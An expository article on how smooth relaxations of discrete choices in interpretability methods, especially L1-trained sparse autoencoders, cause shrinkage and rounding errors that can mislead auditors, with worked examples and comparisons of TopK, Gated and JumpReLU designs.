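# How continuous relaxations of discrete choices mislead interpretability and oversight

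## Discrete questions and the smooth versions that methods answer

A continuous relaxation replaces a discrete problem, in which each choice is yes or no, with a smooth problem in which each choice can take any value in between. Relaxations are common in machine learning because gradient descent, the usual training method, needs quantities that vary smoothly. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, has inherited them. Many of its questions are discrete, such as whether a model represents a given concept while reading a given sentence, or which parts of the model produce a given behaviour. Many of its tools instead solve a smooth version of the question, which can have a different answer.

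A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous list. These numbers are the network's activations. A language model holds one such list for every word or word fragment (token) at every layer. Single entries are hard to interpret, since one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, and researchers therefore look for features, which may extend over many entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term for any model representation that corresponds to a concept humans can interpret. A simple picture of how features combine, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take as their starting point, treats the activation list $h$ as a weighted sum of directions:

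$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input. A feature might stand for "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and on most inputs most strengths are zero. This description is approximate, but it gives us a discrete question to ask about each feature, which is whether $f_i$ is zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to answer this question. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of units, called latents, of which only a few are non-zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from those few. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. A latent may not match a feature that the model uses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*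 (2026) points out that researchers treat the non-zero latents as the active features, so if the wrong latents are non-zero, researchers misidentify the active features, however well the decoder rebuilds the activations.

Other questions concern the model's parts. Current language models are mostly transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activations at each token separately. A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. Each component or connection is in the circuit or out of it. Attention raises a which-one question instead. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a score $s_{t,u}$ for every position $u$ it may read from, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

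$$A_{t,u} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,u})}{\sum_v \exp(s_{t,v})}$$

Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so people can misread the largest as marking the one word that the model used. Here the smoothing is part of the model's own computation, whereas in an SAE or a circuit search the analyst adds it.

Someone overseeing a model needs discrete answers because they have to make discrete decisions, such as whether to release the model, remove a component or flag a conversation. According to Barez and colleagues, evidence from inside the model matters most where behaviour is a poor guide, either because outputs don't reveal an intention such as deception or because the developer has to establish that a capability is absent, and behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. A claim of absence depends on the difference between zero and a small number. If an analysis keeps a component at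 strength 0.05 and an auditor counts it as removed, the auditor's conclusion is about a model without that component, which nobody has run.

### Why direct search fails

The direct way to find a circuit would be to try every subset of components. *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that remains a standard test case. Each of these 156 components is either in the circuit or out of it, so there are $2^{156}$ subsets, or about $9 \times 10^{46}$. To test one subset, a researcher runs the model but replaces the activations outside the subset with their values from a run on an altered input, a technique called activation patching. The closer the patched model's output is to the full model's, the more faithful the circuit. At a billion tests a second, the search would take roughly $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. In general, $n$ components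 have $2^n$ subsets, and a model has far more connections than components.

Testing components one at a time takes only 156 runs, but it can miss how they interact. For example, two heads may do the same job, so removing either one has no effect but removing both destroys the behaviour.

Gradient descent avoids the search. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope gives the change in the error for a small change in that number. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, and the training procedure then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the error. This doesn't work when the quantity is a count or a choice, because the slopes are zero almost everywhere. A count of non-zero latents stays the same under almost any small change and then jumps by one. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for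 Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes gradient-based learning on such mostly flat functions as impractical. Argmax, the operation that picks the largest of several numbers, has the same problem. Its derivative is zero except where the winner changes, and there it does not exist.

Researchers can keep the choices hard and still estimate a useful gradient by making each choice at random, with an adjustable probability, and correlating the choices with the errors that follow. Bengio and colleagues prove that an estimator of this type is correct on average. However, its estimates are noisy, and reducing the noise takes auxiliary models or repeated runs of the network. Most practitioners prefer to smooth the problem.

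### Four ways to smooth a choice

A penalty replaces a count by a sum. The count of non-zero latents, written $\lVert z\rVert_0$ and called L0, is what an SAE should keep low. The standard training loss uses the sum of the latents' absolute sizes, called L1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad \lVert z\rVert_1 = \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $x$ is the activation list, $\hat{x}$ the decoder's reconstruction and $\lambda$ a number that sets the price of activity. Unlike L0, L1 has a usable slope, and it can still drive weak latents to exactly zero. But it charges a strong latent more than a weak one, whereas L0 charges every non-zero latent the same, and it therefore also lowers the strengths of latents that should stay on, an effect called shrinkage.

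A mixture replaces a choice by a blend. For a single component, the analyst introduces a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and computes it from an unrestricted number $\theta$ with the sigmoid function:

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}, \qquad h_{\text{mixed}} = m\,h + (1-m)\,\tilde{h}$$

At $m = 1$ the component keeps its own activation $h$, at $m = 0$ it receives the replacement $\tilde{h}$, and in between it receives a mix of the two. For a choice among several options, a softmax over one adjustable number per option gives the mixing weights.

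A noisy gate adds randomness to the blend so that values near 0 and 1 become more likely. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, start from an exact recipe for drawing one of $n$ options at random: add a particular kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each option's weight and take the largest result. They then replace the argmax by a softmax,

$$X_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_k + G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log \alpha_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}$$

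where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of option $k$, $G_k$ its noise and $\tau$ a temperature. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the draws approach pure choices. At any temperature above zero they remain blends, so a gate of this type never closes completely. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, repaired this with the hard concrete gate. They take a noisy value $s$ between 0 and 1, stretch it past both ends, and cut off what sticks out:

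$$z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\big), \qquad \gamma < 0,\ \zeta > 1$$

With $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and a temperature of 0.5, an undecided gate equals exactly 0 or 1 in about half of the draws and is fractional in the rest. After training, Louizos and colleagues switch off the noise and compute one fixed value per gate, which can also be fractional.

A linearisation leaves the model as it is and smooths the test. Activation patching swaps an activation $h$ for a replacement $\tilde{h}$ and measures the change in some score $M$ of the output. The gradient gives an estimate of that change without the swap:

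$$M(h) - M(\tilde{h}) \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h - \tilde{h})$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping each connection in the network using two forward passes and one backward pass in total, whereas real swaps need a separate run for each connection. The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point stays constant all the way to the replacement.

The straight-through estimator is a compromise between hard and soft. Going forward, the network uses the rounded value $\hat{m}$, which is 0 or 1. Going backward, the training procedure pretends that no rounding took place. Bengio and colleagues introduced the name for a version that copies the gradient across the hard step unchanged. *SafeSeek* (2026), a method for finding the circuits behind safety behaviour in language models, uses a common modern form:

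$$m_{\text{used}} = m + \mathrm{sg}(\hat{m} - m)$$

The operator sg, "stop-gradient", leaves a value unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The terms in $m$ cancel in the forward pass and leave $\hat{m}$, while the derivative with respect to $m$ is 1. The resulting gradient is biased because, as *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) explains, the backward pass differentiates a computation that the forward pass never carried out. The network still runs with hard values during training, so its training error is that of a hard network.

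### The smallest gap

The soft and hard answers can differ even with a single gate. Suppose that a component adds 2 to an output when it is on and 0 when it is off, and that the target is 1. With a soft gate $m$, the output is $2m$ and the squared error is $(2m-1)^2$, which is zero at $m = 0.5$. Both hard settings, $m = 0$ and $m = 1$, have a squared error of 1. The discretisation gap is the change in performance when hard values replace soft ones. Here, the squared error rises from 0 to 1.

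The other devices do no better on this example. Every fractional draw from a hard concrete gate lowers the error, so the gate does best when it is neither reliably open nor reliably closed, and with the noise off it settles at exactly 0.5. When the gate is fully open ($m = 1$), the slope of the error is 4, so the linearisation estimates the error after closing the gate as $1 - 4 = -3$, which is impossible for a squared error. The true error is still 1. The straight-through estimator pushes the gate down whenever it is open and up whenever it is closed, so the gate flips between two equally bad settings, although the error it computes is correct at 1 throughout.

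No rounding rule could have helped with the single gate, since neither hard setting is any good. In other cases, a good hard answer exists and rounding misses it. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, distinguishes the two cases with a second quantity, the discrete optimality gap, which measures how much worse the rounded network is than the best hard network. For the single gate it is zero. Now take 100 gates, each of which adds 1 to the output when on, with the target still at 1. Setting every gate to 0.01 gives zero error, but all the gates then round to 0 and the output misses the target by 1. Switching on exactly one gate would have given zero error. The discretisation gap is 1 in both examples, but in the second the discrete optimality gap is also 1, because a better hard network exists.

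### Three kinds of error

A smooth solution can mislead in three ways: its magnitudes can be wrong, its fractional values can carry hidden information, and rounding it can produce the wrong choice. Magnitudes can be wrong even when the choice is right. An SAE may pick the correct latents but understate their strengths, or a gradient may rank a component as unimportant because the slope is flat where the analyst measured it.

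Fractional values can hide information because they can carry more than their stated meaning. A gate that means "this concept is present" or "absent" carries one bit. The same gate read to two decimal places can take 101 values, which is more than six bits, and later parts of a network can learn to use the extra capacity. Researchers call this leakage. The half-open gate above is a mild case, since its setting of 0.5 halves a signal instead of keeping or removing the component. *SafeSeek* makes a related objection to soft masks over a model's units, arguing that they do not isolate a circuit at all and that rounding them afterwards produces a network that differs from the one in training.

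The clearest evidence on wrong choices comes from outside interpretability, from logic gate networks, which are built from simple Boolean operations such as AND and OR. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of all 16 operations on two inputs. Afterwards, the operation with the largest weight replaces the mixture. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit with weight 0.4 on "pass on A", 0.3 on "pass on B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B". Rounding selects "pass on A" because it has the largest single weight, so the unit then outputs 0 on (0,1) instead of 1. The other two operations both output 1 on that input and have a combined weight of 0.6, but rounding compares their weights separately.

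Gerlach proves that the natural safeguard, waiting until the weights are nearly 0 or 1 before rounding, gives no general guarantee. In some logic gate networks, the soft solution is the best possible and every unit is as close to certain as one likes, but the rounded network is still worse than the best hard network by a fixed amount. The construction needs more units as the certainty grows, much as the 100 gates could become 1,000 gates at 0.001 each. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a unit's certainty also had little relation to the damage from rounding it.

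The loss from discretisation varies widely in practice. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a minimal discretisation gap for logic gate networks on simple image sets such as handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reduced the gap by rounding some layers during training so that the remaining layers could adapt to discrete inputs. The gap shrank further as more layers were rounded this way.

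## How an L1 penalty lowers the activation strengths that a dictionary reports

An SAE's decoder has one direction for each latent, and researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. A dictionary with a single latent is enough to show how much an L1 penalty shrinks activations.

### The one-latent solution

Suppose that the latent's direction has length 1, that the feature is present in the input with strength $x$, and that the SAE gives the latent a strength $f$, which cannot be negative. The SAE loss then reduces to

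$$\mathcal{L}(f) = (x - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0$$

Its slope is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that point is negative and the loss rises all the way from $f = 0$ upwards, so the best permitted value is 0. One formula covers both cases, and statisticians call it soft thresholding:

$$f^* = \max\left(0,\; x - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

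Any penalty, however small, makes the optimal reconstruction imperfect. The squared error is at its minimum when $f = x$, so lowering $f$ slightly barely increases the error but reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit. The total loss keeps falling until $f$ has dropped by $\lambda/2$.

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the penalty takes 0.3 off every strength:

| True strength | Reported strength | Share that survives |
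|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

The true strength in the first case is 4 times that in the second, but the reported strength is 8.5 times as large. A monitor that flags every input with a reported strength above 0.4 would catch the first case but miss the second, whose true strength is 0.5. In the third case, the latent is off even though the feature is present.

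An L0 penalty would not lower the strengths of the latents it keeps. If each non-zero latent adds a flat 0.09 to the loss, the loss is lowest when latents with $x^2 > 0.09$ keep their full strength and the rest are switched off. This leaves 2.0 and 0.5 unchanged and drops 0.25. The L1 penalty above keeps and drops the same latents, so its only error here is in the strengths.

Real dictionaries have many latents, and their directions overlap. Suppose that two latents are on and that the cosine of the angle between their directions is $\rho$. Solving the same minimisation for both strengths together shows that the penalty lowers each of them by

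$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1 + \rho)}$$

as long as both stay above zero. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the loss is 0.3 for perpendicular directions, 0.2 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.6 for $\rho = -0.5$. A latent can therefore lose different amounts on different inputs, depending on which other latents are on.

### From the lasso to sparse autoencoders

Statisticians have known about this bias since the 1990s. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The penalty sets some coefficients to zero and shrinks the others. A common remedy is to select the variables with the lasso and then refit their coefficients without the penalty.

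Researchers adopted the L1 penalty for SAE training for the same reason it became popular in statistics, which is that it is easier to optimize than L0. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on making SAE features more stable, describes L1 as a convex relaxation of L0. Convex means that, for a fixed dictionary, every local minimum is also a global one, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

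In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (February 2024), Wright and Sharkey pointed out that the L1 penalty also causes shrinkage. They derived the one-latent result for a loss that divides the squared error by $d$, the number of entries in the activation list. With a penalty weight $c$, the amount subtracted is then $cd/2$. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model with $d = 512$, and at $c = 0.002$ the formula gives about 0.51. In each of the first five layers, the average length of the reconstructions was between 84% and 89% of the original activations' length, but in the last layer it was 99.5%.

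Length is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because a reconstruction that misses part of an activation is usually shorter even if its strengths have no bias. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore used a different quantity, the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

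The factor $\gamma$ is the single number by which all reconstructions should be divided to minimize their squared error. An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$, and values below 1 indicate shrinkage. On one attention layer of Gemma-7B, a Google language model, $\gamma$ was 0.72 for an SAE with 11 active latents per token and 0.90 for one with 330, which had a much weaker penalty. However, a number of the L1 dictionaries trained on Gemma-7B had $\gamma$ above 1, and one reached 2.18. In the three most extreme cases, fewer than a tenth of the latents ever became active, so these dictionaries were poor in other ways too.

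An average like $\gamma$ also hides how much the loss varies between inputs. For the three inputs in the table above, $\gamma$ is 0.84, an average loss of 16%, although one input has lost 60% of its activation strength and another has lost all of it.

Wright and Sharkey checked this unevenness by retraining their dictionaries without the penalty and recording the factor by which each latent's strength rose. A constant subtraction implies that weak latents need the largest factors, and they did, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of a latent's strength. But the factor was also larger for latents that were active more often, with a correlation of 0.79, and the one-latent formula does not include frequency. The formula explains why the penalty shrinks weak features proportionally more than strong ones, but it does not fully describe a trained dictionary, where interference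 between features also affects the encoder.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder's output, which is used both to detect whether a feature is present (the latent is non-zero) and to estimate how strong it is. Detection needs some kind of penalty, or too many latents would be on, but the penalty only biases the strength estimate. Later designs separate detection from estimation. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026), for example, a threshold determines whether a latent is on, and the SAE does not subtract that threshold from the latent's strength.

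### The refinement test

Nobody knows the true strengths of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot measure the shrinkage by comparing reported strengths with true ones. Gao and colleagues instead adapted the statisticians' refitting remedy into a test. They ran the encoder on a set of activations and recorded which latents were non-zero. They then froze this selection and the decoder, and searched for the strengths of the selected latents that minimise the squared error without the penalty. The search takes small gradient steps and resets any negative strength to zero. Finally, they compared the new strengths with the old ones.

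In the worked example, refinement would raise 1.7 to 2.0 and 0.2 to 0.5. The third strength would stay at 0 because its latent is not in the frozen selection. The test therefore measures how much too low the surviving strengths are, but does not detect features that the penalty has removed.

If a penalty has lowered the activation strengths, they should rise on average when refined without it, and that rise is the evidence of shrinkage. A lower reconstruction error after refinement isn't evidence of shrinkage, because the search can always keep the original strengths, so the error can only fall or stay the same.

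Gao and colleagues found this on language-model activations. Refinement tended to raise the strengths in SAEs with an L1 penalty. In TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest latents and need no penalty, the changes were smaller and were not consistently up or down. In both types, refinement noticeably improved the reconstruction, as well as the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

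The improvement in TopK dictionaries needs another explanation, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) provides one. An SAE's encoder computes all strengths in a single pass, with one linear map followed by a simple non-linear function. The paper proves that such an encoder cannot exactly recover every sparse combination of features if there are more features than activation entries and at least two features can be active together. The linear map has too few independent outputs to set each latent correctly. An optimiser that works on each input separately does not have this limit, so it finds better strengths than the encoder even where no penalty has distorted the encoder's output.

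A July 2026 experiment shows the two effects side by side. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to squeeze 32 artificial features into 8 activation entries. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then trained an L1 dictionary and a TopK dictionary on its activations, each with 128 latents of which about four were on at a time, and refined both on 5,000 new activations:

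| Dictionary | Active latents | Fall in reconstruction error | Mean change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

Refinement closed most of the reconstruction gap in both dictionaries, but it raised the strengths on average only in the L1 dictionary. The TopK strengths also had errors, but the upward and downward corrections cancelled on average. A drop in reconstruction error after refinement is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary had shrinkage.

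This toy model is good evidence about the mechanism. Both dictionaries received the same activations and had almost the same number of active latents, so neither factor can explain the difference in direction. The result on language models agrees, so the difference is unlikely to be peculiar to the toy model. The 22.5% figure, however, cannot be applied to other dictionaries, because the subtraction would be a smaller fraction of a feature's strength if $\lambda$ were lower or the features were stronger. Bal calls the absolute numbers calibration points for an easy case, since real models have far more features and no accessible ground truth.

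The toy model also overstates how much strengths contribute to the problem in a language model. A 91.2% fall in error would put the L1 dictionary well below the unrefined TopK dictionary. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, refinement closed only part of the gap between the two types. The rest must come from the latents that the L1 dictionaries selected or the directions they learned. Even in the toy model, the L1 dictionary learned poorer directions. On average, it had a close match for 77% of the 22 represented features, while TopK had one for all of them.

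### Which uses suffer

Bal names three uses of activation strengths that shrinkage affects: ranking features, setting thresholds for anomaly signals, and comparing inputs. We can use the derivation to work out more exactly when each goes wrong.

The penalty preserves the ranking of active latents if their directions are perpendicular, because they all lose the same amount of strength. If their directions overlap, the order can change. At $\lambda = 0.6$, a latent with a strength of 1.0 drops to 0.4 when it is active on the same input as a latent at $\rho = -0.5$. A third latent with a strength of 0.8, perpendicular to both, drops only to 0.5 and so ranks above the first.

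A threshold still works if a developer sets it using this dictionary's own output on labelled examples, because that output already includes the subtraction. A cut-off of 0.1 on the reported strength is then equivalent to a cut-off of 0.4 on the true strength. But a threshold that comes from elsewhere, such as a dictionary with a different penalty, can fail. A feature with a true strength of 0.5 shows up as 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and as 0.4 at $\lambda = 0.2$, so an auditor who compares the two dictionaries could conclude that the feature has doubled in strength. No threshold can recover a feature whose strength is below $\lambda/2$, because the latent's value is zero whether the feature is weak or absent. In crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once, shrinkage can reduce a latent's whole direction for one of the models to zero.

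When comparing a latent's activations on two inputs, the difference is more reliable than the ratio. If the penalty lowers activations of 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.7 and 0.2, their ratio rises from 4 to 8.5, but their difference stays at 1.5. The difference is preserved only while the latent is on for both inputs and loses the same amount on each.

Lowered strengths also make interventions incomplete. To remove a feature from a model, a researcher can subtract the latent's reported strength times its direction from the activations. In the second row of the first table, this removes only 0.2 of the feature's 0.5 and leaves 0.3. If the model still shows the behaviour afterwards, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the feature was not responsible for it.

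Other uses of the reported strengths are mostly unaffected. In the one-latent case, a higher true strength never gives a lower reported one, so the inputs with the highest reported strengths are still the right ones to read when labeling a latent. A non-zero value is also still good evidence that something is present along the latent's direction. Zeros are less reliable, especially as evidence that a model lacks some feature.

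### Repairs after training

The simplest repair is to multiply each latent's strength by a constant, but this cannot undo a subtraction. For the three inputs in the first table, the best single factor is 1.19, which turns 1.7 into 2.03 and 0.2 into 0.24. The ratio between them is still 8.5 to 1, and the second value is still below the monitor's threshold of 0.4. Adding 0.3 to every non-zero strength would restore the first two values exactly, but the third would stay at zero. In a dictionary with overlapping directions, no single added constant is right for every input.

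Wright and Sharkey measured how much rescaling the latents' activations improves an SAE's reconstructions. They multiplied each latent's activation by a trainable factor, froze the encoder so that the same latents would stay active, and trained the factors without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 6%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rises when SAE reconstructions replace the model's own activations, and the factors removed 16% of that rise. Retraining the decoder as well increased these reductions to 9% and 24%. Wright and Sharkey could not retrain the encoder too, because far more latents became active once it could change.

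Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the directions of an L1 dictionary but rescaled and shifted each latent's activation strength. On a one-layer language model, this removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got from training a new dictionary that separates detecting a latent from estimating its strength. Most of the remaining damage was therefore in the directions. The penalty acts throughout training, so the decoder learns its directions from strengths that are already too low.

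Refitting the strengths on each input, as in the refinement test, is more flexible than either correction, but how well it works depends on the dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, optimised the strengths for each input on artificial data, where the true strengths are known. The correlation between estimated and true strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for a TopK dictionary with nearly correct directions, but stayed at 0.02 for one with mostly wrong directions.

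Refitting also doesn't guarantee that the strengths are the ones the model uses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested this with sentences whose next word should be "is" or "are". They computed how the strengths of a fixed group of latents differed between a singular and a plural sentence, then added that difference to the model's activations to switch its answer. On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the encoder's original strengths switched the answer 175 times. Refitted strengths, scaled so that the intervention had the same overall size, failed to switch 11 of those 175 answers but switched one other. When scaled to match the overall effect on the model's output instead, the refitted strengths gave the same result as the original ones on every input. Zhang and colleagues do not treat either set of strengths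 as correct, so an analyst who refits should check whether a conclusion depends on the refit and on the scaling.

Because the directions are distorted during training, a fuller correction has to begin then. Choi and colleagues use an L1 penalty to select the latents for each input, refit the selected strengths without the penalty, and then update the dictionary. In 16 artificial settings, their method recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly. But the method also replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input and discourages near-duplicate latents, so we can't tell from this result how much the refitting contributed.

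*Aligned Training* describes another approach, p-annealing, which keeps the penalty smooth but changes its shape. It replaces each strength $f$ in the penalty with $f^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0 during training. At $p = 0.5$, the penalty's slope is 1 for a strength of 0.25 but only 0.35 for a strength of 2.0, so it reduces strong activations less. The penalty comes closer to L0 as $p$ falls, but it is no longer convex. In tests on Pythia-160M, about 27% of the latents in dictionaries trained this way were never active.

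Penalizing activation strength does have one advantage over only limiting the number of active latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers the direction along which a model's activations vary most. An SAE can represent a strength of 1 along this direction with a single aligned latent, or with two latents at 60 degrees on either side, each with a strength of 1, whose sideways parts cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a TopK SAE's training objective doesn't favor the first as long as $k$ is large enough to allow both latents. An L1 penalty is twice as large for the second, which is why the paper adds one back to a TopK SAE.

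## Replacing the penalty by a hard selection of features

SAE designs from 2024 onwards avoid most of the shrinkage by separating the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its strength. But the analyst still has to choose how many latents are on for each input, and a bad choice can damage a dictionary more than the penalty did.

### The activation rules

An SAE's encoder first computes a score $\pi_i$ for each latent, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The standard SAE uses the ReLU function, which reports positive scores as strengths and sets the others to zero:

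$$f_i = \max(0,\; \pi_i)$$

Because features overlap, a latent's score is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent. Training can keep the latent off on those inputs by lowering the constant, but this also lowers the strength on every input where the feature is present.

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues has two scores for each latent. One opens or closes a gate, and the other gives the strength:

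$$f_i = \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_i^{\text{gate}} > 0\big]\cdot \max\big(0,\; \pi_i^{\text{mag}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate score, so it no longer pulls down the strength. The gate is a step function, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient to learn from. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also train the positive gate scores to give a good reconstruction on their own, through a frozen copy of the decoder. This adds 50% to the computation in each training step, but Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. The gate still learns from a smooth penalty, so the relaxation now affects which latents are selected but not their strengths.

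If the two scores share their weights up to a scale factor, the Gated encoder is equivalent to a single score with a threshold. This is the JumpReLU rule:

$$f_i = \begin{cases}\pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$, and scores above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the thresholds with a penalty on L0 itself. On a single input, a small change in a threshold almost never changes the loss. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on the few inputs whose score was just above it. In the one-latent case, each of these inputs saves the price $\lambda$ of an active latent but adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

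$$(\theta^2 - \lambda)\; p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the density of inputs whose score is exactly at the threshold. The slope is zero at $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, so a price of 0.09 gives a threshold of 0.3. This is the same cut-off that an exact L0 penalty produces.

The training procedure estimates this slope with a straight-through estimator, which gives the threshold a gradient only when a score falls within a narrow window around it. A window that is too wide biases the estimate, and one that is too narrow makes it noisy. The made-up gradient approximates the actual slope of the average loss, which is not true in general of a gradient copied across a rounding step. With the same number of active latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

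TopK uses neither the penalty nor the thresholds. It keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input, sets any negative ones among them to zero, and switches off all other latents. BatchTopK ranks scores across a whole batch instead. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes it as keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ inputs, so an input with many features can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one can use fewer. After training, developers replace the ranking with a single threshold for all latents, so that the latents that are on for one input don't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

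| Rule | A latent is on when | Penalty in training | Number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | its score is positive | L1 on strengths | depends on $\lambda$ |
| Gated | its gate score is positive | L1 on gate scores | depends on $\lambda$ |
| JumpReLU | its score exceeds its own threshold | L0 | depends on $\lambda$ |
| TopK | its score is positive and among the input's $k$ largest | none | at most $k$ |
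| BatchTopK | its score is among the batch's $n \times k$ largest | none | about $k$ on average |

The main practical argument for TopK and BatchTopK is that the analyst sets the number of active latents directly, instead of finding the right $\lambda$ by trial and error. *AbsTopK* (2025) offers a theoretical argument for hard rules. It derives SAE encoders as a single step of an optimisation algorithm and finds that ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to L0. A hard budget can also be combined with a penalty. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds one of two new penalties to TopK SAEs for image models, penalising the activations before TopK selects among them.

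### How many latents should be on

The toy network from Bal's refinement experiment also shows how much the number of active latents matters. Bal trained L1 and TopK dictionaries at four settings each and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was at least 0.9. The shares below are out of the 22 features that the network represents.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
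|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=4$ | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1, $\lambda=0.1$ | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, $k=6$ | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| L1, $\lambda=0.03$ | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK, $k=9$ | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1, $\lambda=0.01$ | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| TopK, $k=13$ | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| L1, $\lambda=0.003$ | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |

At about 4 active latents, TopK recovers 23 percentage points more of the features than L1. Raising the number of active latents from 4 to 13 lowers TopK's recovery by 89 points. At 13, both rules recover few features, and the difference between them is within the variation between training runs. Each input contains only 1.6 features on average (32 features, each present 5% of the time), so a dictionary with 13 active latents can reconstruct the input from many pieces that are not features. Under both rules, reconstruction error falls as recovery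 gets worse, so an analyst who chose the dictionary with the lowest error would choose the one that recovers the fewest features.

Too few active latents are also harmful. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, with an average of 11 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together and others to exclude each other. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with budgets of 5, 11 and 18 active latents. The SAE with a budget of 11 learned the true features exactly. With 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures of features, and with 5, every latent was affected.

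They also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to 5 active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, which in this case would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary.

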